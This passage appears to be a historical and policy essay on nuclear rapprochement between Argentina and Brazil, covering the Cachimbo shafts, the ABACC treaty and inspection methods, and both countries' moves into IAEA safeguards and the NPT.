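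Some of the Brazilian army's objections are harder to take seriously. In September 1985 the army minister, General Leônidas Pires Gonçalves, said publicly that Argentina could test a bomb at any time and asked for money for Brazil's programme. Rubens Ricupero, then a special adviser to Sarney, thought the general was using Argentina to get a bigger budget. Another diplomat, Sebastião do Rego Barros, remembered an army briefing at which officers claimed that Brazil's ammunition would last five hours in a war with Argentina, and Ornstein told the conference that in that case Argentina's would have lasted one hour.

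The two countries were also suspicious of each other. In October 1985 Brazilian military aircraft twice left their planned routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu. Argentina asked the Brazilian embassy for an explanation but did not let the flights disrupt the presidents' first meeting a month later. Castro Neves pointed out that Argentine aircraft had made similar flights over a Brazilian air base and the reactor site at Angra dos Reis.

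### The Foz do Iguaçu declaration

Alfonsín and Sarney met on the border on 29 and 30 November 1985. Alfonsín visited the Itaipu dam, which Argentina had opposed for years, and each side later said the visit had been its idea. The two presidents also signed a declaration on nuclear policy, which their ambassadors to the United Nations circulated in *Letter dated 22 January 1986 from the Permanent Representatives* (Muñiz and Maciel, 1986).

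The declaration repeated that both countries would use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. It set up a joint working group under the two foreign ministries, with members from the nuclear commissions and companies, and required it to meet within 120 days. One of the group's tasks was to create "mechanisms to safeguard the prevailing interests of peace, security and development" in the region, which was the closest the declaration came to inspection. It did not open any plants to inspection or require a list of nuclear material.

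Argentina had wanted the declaration to commit both countries to bilateral safeguards, but Brazil had offered the working group instead. The group was modeled on a committee Brazil already had with the United States. Castro Neves said Brazil had agreed to that committee mostly to buy time. Brazil may have had the same motive for the new group, but it turned out to be more useful. It met about every four months, arranged visits by technicians and worked out joint positions for international meetings. In December 1986 Argentine scientists visited IPEN, the São Paulo institute where the navy had developed its centrifuges.

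Brazil had avoided inspection but kept the talks going, and Argentina had gained a regular meeting at which it could keep asking for inspections. Neither country had a way to check a worrying report about the other, and such a report arrived within nine months.

### The shafts at Cachimbo

In August 1986 *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the air force had drilled two deep shafts for nuclear explosions at its base in the Serra do Cachimbo, in northern Brazil. The Brazilian government told Argentina in an unofficial note that the shafts were for storing nuclear waste. Saracho said that relations were very good at the time and that Argentina did not ask for more.

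The explanation was not convincing. Ornstein said that Argentina would not have chosen such a place for nuclear waste and accepted that the site could have been meant for a test. Castro Neves had visited in 1984 and 1985 and found so much underground water that the site was unsuitable for waste or explosions. According to Spektor, the Brazilian government denied until 1990 that it had a test site there.

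Castro Neves confirmed that the air force minister, Délio Jardim de Mattos, had proposed that Brazil set off a "peaceful" nuclear explosion on 14 March 1985, the day before the military left power, to show what the regime had achieved. In the proposal, the minister admitted that Brazil lacked the technical means and suggested using the highly enriched uranium from China. Castro Neves doubted that there was enough for a bomb. Figueiredo called the plan "Délio's madness" and dropped it.

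Participants say Argentina did not break off the talks because the shafts puzzled them more than frightened them. Ornstein thought that someone in Brazil's armed forces had taken an early step on local initiative, and he saw no sign that a test was near. A shaft is useless without a device, and Argentina's nuclear engineers had a fair idea of how far Brazil was from having one. Alfonsín's government also decided that a public row would do more harm than good.

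There are two reasons to discount this calm a little. At a workshop in 1996, when memories were 16 years fresher, nobody challenged the view that Cachimbo had seriously worried officials and scientists in both countries. The Argentines also seem to have judged the danger without knowing about the Chinese uranium. Their conclusion was right, as far as anyone can tell, but they reached it without seeing the site or having a full list of Brazil's nuclear material.

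### The presidents visit the plants

Alfonsín then invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, which no international inspector had the right to enter. Saracho described this as a unilateral gesture. Argentina belonged to a group of six countries urging the superpowers to disarm, so it needed to set an example. The Argentines hoped Brazil would reciprocate but did not make this a condition.

Brazilian officials saw at once that they would have to open their own enrichment plant, which the navy ran at Aramar, in Iperó. Nazaré, the CNEN president, advised against it, fearing that one visit would lead to demands for more openness. Castro Neves thought he was mainly worried about losing influence at home. The navy's leaders raised no objection, although some of its engineers disliked the idea of strangers looking round.

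Cooperation was therefore politically harder for Sarney than for Alfonsín. Argentina's armed forces had lost the Falklands War in 1982 and were too weak to resist Alfonsín, whose government was prosecuting the former military rulers. Sarney had to overrule powerful people his government still partly depended on.

| Date | Plant | What the presidents agreed there |
|---|---|---|
| July 1987 | Pilcaniyeu, Argentina (enrichment) | To end the secrecy around their nuclear programmes, in a declaration named after the city of Viedma |
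| April 1988 | Iperó, Brazil (enrichment) | To turn the working group into a permanent committee |
| November 1988 | Ezeiza, Argentina (reprocessing) | To continue the dialogue and co-operation |

The declarations come from a list in NEI Magazine. One chapter of the oral history places Alfonsín's return visit at Resende in 1986, but Spektor also places it at Iperó in April 1988.

Sarney visited Pilcaniyeu with about a hundred people. In September 1987, before Alfonsín's return visit, Brazil announced that it too had enriched uranium. Before the announcement, Sarney sent Ricupero to Buenos Aires with a personal letter. He chose a close aide rather than a foreign ministry diplomat to show that the message came from the president. Alfonsín read the letter, thanked Ricupero and chatted about Argentina's elections.

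The letter returned the courtesy of 1983 and came just as late, when Brazil's centrifuges had been running for more than five years. But the announcement changed the politics inside Brazil. Ricupero said it was "as if we had tied the game". While Brazilians believed they were behind, the nuclear establishment could argue that any agreement would freeze Argentina's lead. That argument was much weaker once both countries could enrich uranium.

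Ornstein said that the hosts of these tours gave visitors access to practically everything except commercially valuable manufacturing details, and that the presidents could not follow much of the technical explanation. The experts who came with them could judge a plant's size and roughly what it could do. At Ezeiza, for example, the reprocessing plant still lacked the equipment to cut up spent fuel and dispose of the waste, so it could not yet separate plutonium from a reactor's fuel.

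That was useful information, but much less than safeguards provide. The host chose the plant and the date, nobody checked the uranium against the operator's records, and the visitors had no right to return. The CNEA's tour for the American attaché had shown how badly a visit could mislead someone, although a party of enrichment specialists would have been harder to fool. Visitors to one plant also learn nothing about what is happening elsewhere. Sarney showed Alfonsín the navy's centrifuges at Iperó, but not the air force's shafts at Cachimbo.

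The visits probably mattered more for their effect on the host governments. A president who has shown a secret plant to a foreign leader and a hundred guests cannot easily make it secret again, and the officers who run the plant have learned that the president can let outsiders in. Nazaré correctly predicted that one visit would lead to others.

Technical co-operation did not keep pace. At Ezeiza the presidents also backed a joint project to design a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fissile material than it uses. Ornstein said that neither government funded the project, and it gradually ended.

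### Collor closes Cachimbo

Fernando Collor, who succeeded Sarney in March 1990, had won a direct election and was more willing to confront the military. On 18 September 1990, he went to Cachimbo and closed one of the shafts in front of the press. At the event, the environment secretary, José Lutzenberger, urinated into the shaft. According to Castro Neves, the air force had lost another shaft to flooding, and the third was later shut.

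The ceremony gave Argentina better evidence than the 1986 note had, because Brazil's president was now publicly treating the site as shameful. But it could not show what the air force had in its laboratories.

In 2005 Sarney told an interviewer that he had ordered the military to close Cachimbo and that they had disobeyed. Castro Neves thought Sarney was exaggerating his own part, and said Sarney had known about the shafts since taking office. If Sarney's account is true, he did not control the site while he was giving Alfonsín assurances; if it is false, he knew about the site and left it open. In either case, Argentina could not rely on the trust between the two presidents, which Mallea and colleagues consider critical to the rapprochement, to find out what the Brazilian air force was doing.

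Ten weeks after the ceremony, Collor and Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, agreed to begin mutual inspections. This came seven years after Bignone's letter to Figueiredo and thirteen years after Findley first suggested the idea.

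## 1990 to 1991: the joint agency and how it inspects

Collor and Menem met at Foz do Iguaçu on 28 November 1990 and issued a declaration on common nuclear policy. According to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International, it created a common system of accounting for nuclear material, began reciprocal inspections and started negotiations with the IAEA on a joint safeguards agreement. It also committed both countries to work towards bringing the Treaty of Tlatelolco fully into force. The two countries therefore already expected to admit IAEA inspectors when they agreed to inspect each other.

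The accounting rules were not very original. Officials first drafted the Common System in 1990 to fit INFCIRC/66, the IAEA's rules for listed plants. Once the governments had decided to sign a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA, officials rewrote it to fit INFCIRC/153, the model for NPT members. This history comes from *30 years of ABACC*, by Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, who all worked for the agency. Argentina and Brazil had refused to join the NPT for more than two decades, yet they were soon using accounting rules compatible with it. They seem to have objected mostly to who had to accept the checks, and much less to how inspectors count uranium.

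### What the Bilateral Agreement bans and protects

Foreign ministers Guido Di Tella of Argentina and Francisco Rezek of Brazil signed the Bilateral Agreement at Guadalajara on 18 July 1991. It took effect on 12 December, after both congresses had approved it. The IAEA circulated the text to other governments as INFCIRC/395, *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina and the Federative Republic of Brazil*. The United Nations' *Treaty Series* (2000) prints the Portuguese and Spanish originals with an English translation. The treaty is short, with 22 articles and a six-article annex.

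In Article I, each country promises to use all the nuclear material and plants under its control only for peaceful purposes. It may not test, use, make or acquire a nuclear weapon, or store one for somebody else. It must also prevent anyone from doing these things on its territory.

The article's third paragraph deals with peaceful nuclear explosions, which Tlatelolco still allowed. *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018) gives this as the reason other countries did not think Tlatelolco was enough to stop proliferation. Because there is currently no technical way to tell a peaceful nuclear explosive from a military one, the new treaty bans them all "for as long as this technical limitation remains". Critics of Article 18 of Tlatelolco had pointed out the same limitation in 1968. The wording let both governments give up peaceful explosions without admitting that they had been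 wrong to claim a right to them. The ban would lapse for a nuclear charge that could not serve as a weapon, but nobody has invented one, so the condition has made no practical difference.

Article II preserves each country's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, a phrase the NPT also uses, and lets each country protect its industrial, technological and trade secrets. Article III preserves the right to use nuclear energy to power any type of vehicle, "including submarines", and classes this as a peaceful use. This mattered to Brazil because its navy still wanted a nuclear-powered submarine.

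The submarine clause leaves a large gap in the inspections. While nuclear material is used for propulsion, the annex to the Bilateral Agreement suspends inspections, access to records and the usual reports. ABACC still registers the total quantity and composition of this material and any transfer of it abroad, and normal checks resume when the propulsion use ends. INFCIRC/153 has a similar exception, but a state that uses it must first make an arrangement with the IAEA. The annex is also looser because it extends the suspension to "other activities which by their nature require a special procedure" without defining them.

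Article IV requires both countries to put all nuclear material in all their nuclear activities under the Common System, including material they control abroad. Unlike the NPT, the treaty gives both members the same duties. Neither country can change it without the other's consent.

### Two officials for every job

The treaty gives ABACC two organs, a Commission and a Secretariat. The Commission has four members, two from each government. It sets policy, supervises the Secretariat, appoints its professional staff and approves its budget and the list of inspectors. The Secretariat, based in Rio de Janeiro, runs the inspections.

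ABACC fills most of its senior posts by nationality. The most senior Argentine and the most senior Brazilian alternate as Secretary each year, and an Argentine had to go first because the headquarters is in Brazil. In 2021 ABACC had six professional staff from each country and ten administrative and support staff, according to its annual report, *Relatório Anual 2021*. Four technical sections handle planning and evaluation, operations, accounting, and technical support. Each has one Argentine and one Brazilian head, according to a letter from the two governments in the UN General Assembly's *Observer status for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control* (2025).

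Each government proposes inspectors from its own nuclear sector, and the Commission approves a list. The Secretariat calls them up for particular missions rather than employing them permanently. Inspectors from each country inspect the other country's plants. There were 46 Argentine and 51 Brazilian inspectors in 2021, and ABACC gives a total of 98 for 2025. In October 2026, ten new Argentine inspectors took a week-long course at the headquarters of Argentina's nuclear regulator.

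Borrowing inspectors is cheap and, as ABACC itself points out, gives it people who know from the inside how such plants work. But the inspectors then return to employers who depend on one of the two governments. Article XII addresses this by making inspectors answerable only to the Secretariat during a mission, though it doesn't cover their careers afterwards.

Cross-inspection makes the problem less serious than it sounds. If Brazil were hiding uranium, the inspectors looking for it would be Argentines, whose employers at home would normally want them to find it. National loyalty, which would hinder the inspection if Brazilians checked Brazilian plants, would then help it.

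This argument assumes that the inspectors' own government wants to know what they find. Argentina chose not to press Brazil over the shafts at Cachimbo in 1986, and an Argentine inspector who found something awkward in Brazil during a friendly period might feel pressure to let it go too. The paired officials might not help, since the Brazilian one would have even less reason to pursue it.

ABACC would have little protection if both governments wanted to ignore violations or break the treaty together. They fund it, their appointees on the Commission can instruct the Secretariat, and they can amend the treaty whenever they both agree. ABACC maintains that the two countries "must guarantee its institutional independence", but no article of the treaty contains such a guarantee. Before the inspections were fully under way, the Wisconsin Project's *Keeping the Lid on Nuclear Arms* said that an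 independent system was proving difficult to set up, and that one was needed to convince the world after decades of secret work. ABACC is reasonably independent of either government on its own, which is what Argentina and Brazil needed, but other countries needed it to be independent of the two acting together.

An Argentine engineer who inspects a Brazilian enrichment plant may learn secrets that would be useful to Argentina's nuclear industry. Article XIV forbids inspectors and officials to reveal confidential information about either country's plants, even after they leave ABACC. But each country punishes its own nationals, so if the engineer passed those secrets on, Brazil would have to rely on Argentina to prosecute.

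### Seventy-six sites and about a hundred inspections a year

ABACC began inspecting in 1992. The governments' letter of August 2025 counts 76 sites and more than 100 inspections a year, while ABACC lists 75 facilities for 2025. The letter gives this breakdown, which includes a few sites still under construction:

| Type of site | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion and fuel fabrication | 9 | 2 |
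| Enrichment | 2 | 3 |
| Power reactors | 5 | 3 |
| Research reactors and similar units | 6 | 7 |
| Laboratories, stores and others | 29 | 10 |
| Total | 51 | 25 |

According to NTI, Argentina has about twice as many sites as Brazil and received 65 inspections in 2011 to Brazil's 45, though the same rules apply to both countries. Much of the difference comes from laboratories and storage facilities. Brazil has more enrichment plants, which take more work to inspect than a small storage facility.

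The amount of work varies from year to year. The figures below for 2020 come from Marzo and colleagues, those for 2021 from the annual report, those for 2023 from *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024), and those for 2025 from ABACC's website. An inspector-day is one inspector working for one day, including preparation and writing up.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
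| Inspections | 114 | 107, plus 62 design visits | about 167, including visits | 119 |
| Inspector-days | 889 | 1,136 | 874 | – |
| Non-destructive measurements | 650 | 1,545 | 741 | – |
| Items weighed | 177 | 169 | 179 | – |
| Samples of nuclear material | 34 | 38 | 42 | 45 |
| Environmental swipe samples | 38 | 34 | 55 | – |
| Seals applied | 805 | 1,043 | 862 | – |
| Cameras | 34 | 44 | 39 | 45 |

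The 2020 figures work out to about eight inspector-days per inspection, so a typical visit is a few people at a plant for a few days. Some jobs are much larger. In 2021 the operator of Brazil's Angra 2 reactor moved spent fuel into dry storage in two campaigns, and monitoring the transfers took 139 inspector-days in the field.

Marzo and colleagues report that over 30 years the uranium under ABACC's control tripled and the plutonium grew fivefold, while the number of officers stayed the same. The two countries held 4,226 significant quantities at the end of 2021, and the figure for 2025 was 4,780. A significant quantity is the IAEA's unit for roughly enough material to make a bomb possible. The count includes material that would first need enriching or reprocessing, so it doesn't measure how close the countries were to a weapon.

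ABACC is cheap compared with the plants it inspects. NTI puts its total cost at around $20 million for a period in which it carried out just over 1,200 inspections, or roughly $17,000 per inspection including overheads. That figure is old and may leave out salaries that the inspectors' home employers paid.

### One inspection from start to finish

Before ABACC inspects a plant, it receives a description of the plant's design in a form called the Technical Questionnaire. Its staff visit to confirm that the building matches the description, and they repeat the check from time to time because operators alter their plants. The Secretariat then negotiates an Application Manual with the country concerned, and the Commission approves it. The manual sets out what ABACC may check at that plant and how.

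The manual sets stricter or looser rules depending on the kind and amount of material, how fast it moves through the plant and how quickly someone could convert it for a weapon. An enrichment plant therefore gets more attention than a store of natural uranium. The Common System starts to apply when uranium is pure enough to go into fuel or an enrichment plant, rather than at the mine, and stops when the material has become too dilute or too hard to recover to be of nuclear use.

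The operator keeps a running account of its nuclear material, and the country's own nuclear authority passes reports to ABACC. NTI describes three kinds of report. An inventory change report lists what has come in and gone out, for instance each month. A physical inventory listing records what staff found when they stopped and counted everything, usually once a year. A material balance report compares the two. ABACC processed 509 accounting reports in 2021.

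Before a mission, the inspectors go to ABACC's headquarters. The operations staff tell them which parts of the plant to inspect, whether it is running and whether earlier visits left any questions open. The accounting staff give them working papers showing the stock of nuclear material at the last inspection, every reported change since then and the stock that should be there now. The inspectors also agree on a plan for measurements and samples, and collect seals, sample flasks and instruments.

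At the plant, the inspectors first audit the books by comparing the operator's records with the reports ABACC has received and with the working papers. If the operator recorded a shipment of 20 drums and the report listed 18, the inspectors can find the discrepancy from the documents alone.

They then count the drums, cylinders or fuel assemblies and check their identification numbers. A count doesn't show what is inside the containers, so the inspectors weigh some and measure them with radiation detectors. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of known energies, so inspectors can estimate the enrichment by holding a detector against a drum, without opening it. They call this non-destructive assay.

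Measuring every item would take too long at a large plant, so the inspectors pick items at random. Suppose, as an illustration, that a store holds 100 drums, that the operator has emptied 10 of them and refilled them with something else, and that a measurement always exposes a false one. If inspectors measure 20 drums, the chance of missing all 10 false ones is

(80 × 79 × … × 71) ÷ (100 × 99 × … × 91) ≈ 0.095,

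so they would catch the fraud about 90 per cent of the time. If only one drum were false, they would catch it only 20 per cent of the time. Random sampling is good at finding a theft spread over many containers and poor at finding one altered container, so a plan has to take account of how much material each container holds. With highly enriched uranium, a few containers could be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would need to measure nearly all of them.

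For greater precision, the inspectors take small samples of material, which laboratories in Argentina and Brazil analyse for total uranium and uranium-235. Enrichment plants handle uranium as uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive gas that is awkward to sample and transport. ABACC developed a method that captures the gas on alumina pellets, and the governments' letter describes it as less intrusive and cheaper than the usual methods. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths to pick up dust, which contains particles of whatever the plant has processed. Particles more enriched than the operator declared would be evidence of undeclared work, even if the material itself had been removed.

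Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If the numbered seal on a container is intact at the next visit, inspectors need not measure the contents again. Cameras record movements in places such as spent-fuel ponds, and inspectors review the pictures and service the equipment. ABACC can also check remotely whether its equipment is working at Angra 2, Atucha II and Embalse (another Argentine reactor).

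ABACC and the IAEA make unannounced inspections at enrichment plants and short-notice random inspections at fuel factories to make it harder for a state to borrow material for the day of an inspection. These inspections are useful against an operator who moves drums at the last minute, but less useful against one who has kept up a false account for years.

The inspection process starts from what a country has declared, so it would not by itself have led anyone to the shafts at Cachimbo, which were not a declared nuclear plant and, as far as anyone knows, never held any uranium. According to NTI, ABACC can use special inspections to reach additional places when its information is inadequate, but someone must first have a reason to suspect a place.

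### Three missing kilograms

The central calculation is a balance like a shop's stocktake. Take an invented plant that starts the year with 1,200 kg of nuclear material, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. Its books should then show

1,200 + 300 − 280 = 1,220 kg.

The staff stop work, measure everything and find 1,217 kg. The missing 3 kg is material unaccounted for, and the inspectors have to decide whether it matters.

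It could easily be a measurement error. Scales and assays are imperfect, and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. Suppose that each of the four totals has a typical random error of 0.2 per cent, which is an assumption for the example and not a figure for any real plant. The errors are then about 2.4 kg on the opening stock, 0.6 kg on receipts, 0.56 kg on shipments and 2.43 kg on the closing stock. If they are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

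√(2.4² + 0.6² + 0.56² + 2.43²) ≈ 3.5 kg.

A difference of 3 kg is smaller than that, so it is not evidence of theft. If the plant could measure four times as accurately, to 0.05 per cent, the combined error would be about 0.9 kg. A 3 kg difference would then be more than three times the typical error, and the operator would have to explain it. This is why ABACC's inspectors check the operator's instruments as well as the material.

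How much 3 kg matters also depends on what it is:

| If the 3 kg were | Amount that counts | Share of one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 4 per cent | 0.12 kg of uranium-235 | 0.16 per cent |
| Uranium enriched to 90 per cent | 2.7 kg of uranium-235 | 11 per cent |
| Plutonium | 3 kg | 38 per cent |

With 4 per cent fuel, all 1,500 kg that passed through the plant would contain only 60 kg of uranium-235. That is less than one significant quantity, so nobody could have taken enough for a bomb from this plant in a year, though the inspectors would still want an explanation.

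Plutonium would be far more worrying. Three yearly losses of 3 kg would together exceed the 8 kg threshold, so inspectors have to check the total over several years as well as each year's balance. Measurement error is also a bigger problem. With a typical error of 3.5 kg, a theft of 8 kg would be only 2.3 times the error. An inspectorate that raised the alarm at three times the error, to avoid accusing honest operators, would miss it. Accounting alone can't protect a plant that handles plutonium on this scale, so inspectors would have to rely much more on seals and cameras.

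A perfect balance does not prove honesty either. An operator who had removed 3 kg could record shipments of 283 kg instead of 280, and the books would match the stock exactly. ABACC can catch this by comparing the operator's record with the receiving plant's report, which would show only 280 kg unless that plant falsely reported 283 kg too. The annex to the treaty provides for comparing the measurements of senders and recipients.

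### From a discrepancy to a breach

Inspectors are the first to judge any discrepancy they find. In their report, they must state what they checked, whether they think the checks were adequate and which discrepancies remain. They soon return to their ordinary jobs, so Gonzalez and colleagues stress that the report must be detailed and conclusive enough for others to follow up. ABACC's permanent staff then evaluate the report and the results, and notify the inspected country's nuclear authority of their conclusions.

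Most discrepancies presumably have ordinary explanations, such as a mistyped weight. The staff follow them up at once, and more urgently if the material or the plant is sensitive. If they cannot resolve a discrepancy, it may become an anomaly, which the Secretariat reports to the Commission. The Commission informs the country concerned, which must put the matter right. If the Commission finds that a country has broken the treaty, it informs both governments.

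Article XIII of the treaty requires the Secretariat to tell the Commission immediately of any discrepancy in a country's records that staff find when evaluating an inspection. The procedure that Marzo and colleagues describe is less strict. Staff first try to resolve discrepancies with the country, then report those that remain. That spares the Commission many reports of clerical errors, but gives staff some discretion over what the other government hears.

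The Commission's two Argentine and two Brazilian members would then have to deal with the anomaly. On paper, they could deadlock over a violation. The treaty leaves the Commission to write its own voting rule. If it requires a majority, the two members from the accused country could block a finding by voting together, and if it requires unanimity, either of them could block it alone.

A deadlock in the Commission would do less damage than it might seem, because the other government would already know what the inspection found. Its two commissioners would have received the Secretariat's report, and its own nationals would have carried out the inspection. That government could also respond without a finding by the Commission, because Article XIX allows either country to terminate the treaty, or suspend all or part of it, if the other commits serious non-compliance.

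But nobody is assigned to decide what counts as "serious". Article XVIII leaves disagreements about the treaty to diplomacy, with no court or arbitrator. The injured country would have to notify the secretaries-general of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. It might struggle to prove its case to them because the confidentiality rules stop ABACC from releasing sensitive details of a plant without the consent of both governments, including the accused one.

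The treaty's only penalty for cheating is that the other country can stop keeping its own promises. If Brazil cheated, Argentina could stop admitting Brazilian inspectors and free itself from the ban on weapons. This threat deters Brazil if Brazil values Argentina's restraint, which was the point of the bargain. But it would be awkward to carry out, because ending the treaty would end the inspections just when Argentina most needed to know what Brazil was doing. Argentina might avoid this by suspending only part of the treaty, as long as Brazil kept co-operating. Either country can also leave for any reason with six months' notice.

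A government that wanted to obstruct ABACC would probably act before any vote on a violation. Its commissioners could delay the budget, hold up staff appointments or object to names on the list of inspectors. The other government would notice, but would find it harder to call any of these a breach.

The published record doesn't show how the Commission would handle a serious case. ABACC reported in 2015 that it had found no indication of diversion or non-compliance, according to NTI, and the Secretariat concluded in its report for 2021 that both countries had kept to all the terms of the treaty. If the Commission split, other governments would hear an accusation from one country and a denial from the other, with nothing from ABACC to help them decide which to believe. On 13 December 1991, the day after the treaty took effect, Argentina, Brazil and ABACC signed an agreement in Vienna that gave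 the IAEA the right to reach its own conclusions.

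## 1991 to 1998: bringing in the IAEA and joining the treaty

ABACC alone could not satisfy other governments, because Argentina and Brazil jointly controlled it. According to *Proceso de cooperación nuclear Argentina-Brasil* (García Montes, 2024), some of those governments thought the rapprochement of the 1980s had depended too much on individual presidents, whose successors might drop it. They also thought the two countries might build a bomb together. A joint bomb was never likely, since the two governments had not found the money even for a joint reactor design.

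Both countries also needed technology from abroad. The American export law of 1978 required comprehensive IAEA safeguards, so ABACC's inspections would not have been enough. *Revisiting NPT Membership* (Reis da Silva and Mallmann, 2019) describes two governments that were opening their economies and wanted American goodwill. Argentina depended on foreign lenders, and both countries hoped to get advanced equipment such as supercomputers. Francisco Rezek, the foreign minister who signed the Bilateral Agreement for Brazil, said Brazil might even give up its nuclear submarine if the project kept it from getting other American technology.

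The two governments had planned since November 1990 to negotiate with the IAEA, and they signed an agreement with it on 13 December 1991. They had built their own system first, so the IAEA had to fit in with it. Jorge Coll signed for ABACC, which had not yet inspected any plants.

### What the IAEA can check

The resulting treaty, called the Quadripartite Agreement, is between Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA. The full text is in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991). In Article 1, the two countries accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in all their nuclear activities, which the Bilateral Agreement already covered.

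Under Article 2, ABACC runs the accounts and carries out its own inspections, and the IAEA verifies the findings of the Common System. The IAEA must make independent measurements and observations rather than just review ABACC's paperwork. Each month, ABACC sends the IAEA a report on what material has entered and left each part of a plant, along with its inspection reports. The IAEA uses these figures to keep a separate inventory and sends inspectors to check them. It then tells ABACC how much material it estimates is unaccounted for and how accurate that estimate is.

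The agreement limits how much the IAEA can inspect, using the same kind of formula as other comprehensive agreements. A reactor can receive at most 50 inspector-days of routine inspection a year. For a plant that handles uranium enriched to no more than 5 per cent, the ceiling is

100 + 0.4 × E inspector-days,

where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". This unit gives more weight to more enriched material. For uranium enriched to at least 1 per cent, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A fuel factory that handles 100 tonnes of 4 per cent uranium in a year therefore has

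100,000 × 0.04² = 160 effective kilograms,

and a ceiling of 164 inspector-days. Plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium have a ceiling of at least 450. These are maximums, and the IAEA must take ABACC's inspections into account when it decides how much to do. It must also judge how effective ABACC is, including whether plant operators are independent of ABACC's safeguards.

The agreement also gives other governments a way to get an answer if ABACC's Commission deadlocks, which the Bilateral Agreement did not. If the IAEA's board finds that the agency cannot verify that material has stayed out of weapons, the board can report the case to the UN Security Council. Neither country can take that finding to arbitration, although a five-member tribunal can settle most other disputes. The IAEA can also inspect additional places if the country agrees, and the board can demand action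 if the matter is urgent.

### Two inspectorates at the same plant

A protocol to the agreement requires ABACC and the IAEA to reach independent conclusions while avoiding unnecessary duplication. These duties are in tension. Operators would have to stop work and pay for the interruption twice if the inspectorates did everything separately, but the IAEA's conclusion would add very little to ABACC's if they shared everything.

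Under the protocol, the two agencies do the fieldwork together where they can and judge the results separately. They plan inspections jointly and use compatible procedures. When both need samples of nuclear material, they take them at the same time from the same randomly chosen containers. They also share cameras and other equipment, which saves money and avoids crowding plants with duplicates. A liaison committee of the four parties meets at least once a year to deal with problems.

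Sampling the same containers has a cost, however. Suppose again that 10 of a store's 100 drums are false, that each agency samples 20 drums, and that a sample always exposes a false one. One agency has a 9.5 per cent chance of missing them all. If the other agency chose its own 20 at random, the chance that both would miss would be

0.095 × 0.095 ≈ 0.009,

or less than 1 per cent. If they sample the same 20 drums, it stays at 9.5 per cent. What they gain is a check on each other's measurements, since two laboratories that disagree about the same drum know that the difference is not between drums. Sharing a camera carries a similar risk, because someone who managed to tamper with it could deceive both agencies at once.

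Joint work matters most at enrichment plants, where inspectors have to rule out undeclared enrichment without learning how the machines work. Article 82 lets the IAEA make some of its routine visits unannounced, and the protocol requires the IAEA and ABACC to co-ordinate even these as far as is feasible. When practicable, the IAEA must also tell ABACC and the country the general periods in which it expects to inspect. This notice makes unannounced visits somewhat more predictable, but an operator who knows only the period still can't run an undeclared process during it without risking detection.

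The inspectors also take swipe samples at enrichment plants. The 1991 agreement does not list this technique, but it allows the IAEA to use "other objective methods" that have proved technically feasible.

### A two-year wait and a change to Tlatelolco

The Quadripartite Agreement took effect on 4 March 1994, after Brazil's Congress approved it. Until then, ABACC was the only inspectorate with a right to enter plants that earlier IAEA agreements did not cover, including the enrichment plants at Pilcaniyeu and Iperó. The new agreement suspended each country's older IAEA agreements that did not involve a supplier, and the IAEA agreed to seek the suppliers' consent to suspend the rest. The promises in the older agreements not to use the listed items for any military purpose stayed in force.

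Argentina and Brazil were also trying to bring Tlatelolco into force, but they wanted to change it first. Under the original text, a member that suspected another of cheating could ask the council of the treaty's regional organisation to send inspectors. Argentina and Brazil thought this could cause conflicts. Together with Chile, they proposed amendments under which only the IAEA could carry out these special inspections. The treaty's members adopted the amendments on 26 August 1992.

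Argentina and Brazil had just agreed to inspect each other, yet they trusted the IAEA more than a council of their neighbours. This is evidence against the idea that states simply prefer inspectors from countries of equal standing. One likely reason for the choice is that most of those neighbours had few nuclear plants to open in return. Each country had accepted inspection by one rival with a similar programme and as much to reveal, which is much narrower than accepting inspection by peers in general.

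The amended treaty took effect for Argentina in January 1994. It took effect for Brazil on 30 May, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Decreto 1246* (1994), when the government waived the conditions it had been waiting to see met since 1967.

### Argentina joins the NPT

By the middle of 1994, both countries had twice agreed to ban nuclear weapons and had IAEA inspectors in all their declared plants, so the NPT would add little to their obligations. Argentine supporters of joining argued that staying outside the treaty therefore did little except make people suspicious.

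Reis da Silva and Mallmann describe the government's other reasons for joining the treaty. It had decided that the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states recognised a fact and was not discriminatory. It thought it could protect its industrial secrets, and it had given up its claim to peaceful nuclear explosions by supporting a ban on nuclear tests. Argentina used to blame the treaty's supporters for denying it technology, but the government now concluded that it lacked access because it had not joined.

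But joining the NPT meant giving up a position that Argentina's diplomats had defended for decades and that many Argentines associated with an independent nuclear industry. The decision was also part of a wider alignment with the United States under Menem, who had already sent forces to the Gulf War. A critic could reasonably say that the NPT divided states just as unequally in 1994 as in 1968, and that only Argentina's need for American support had changed.

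Argentina's Congress approved the NPT on 23 December 1994. In the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 24 January 1995 from the Permanent Mission of Argentina* (1995), the government said it wanted to take part as a full member in that April's conference, which would decide how long the treaty should last. Argentina deposited its instrument of accession, the document by which a state formally joins, in Washington on 10 February 1995. Clinton (1995), in *Statement on Argentina's Accession to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, welcomed Argentina the same day as a partner for the 170 countries already in the treaty. Argentina was therefore a member in time for the decision to extend the treaty indefinitely, including its division between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states.

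### Brazil follows

Argentina's accession left Brazil and Cuba as the only countries in the Americas outside the treaty. Brazil could no longer point to a neighbour with the same objections, as it had for nearly thirty years. On 20 June 1997, President Fernando Henrique Cardoso asked Congress to approve Brazil's accession. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Brazil Near to Signing NPT* (1997) quotes Cardoso saying it was time "to influence the process from within".

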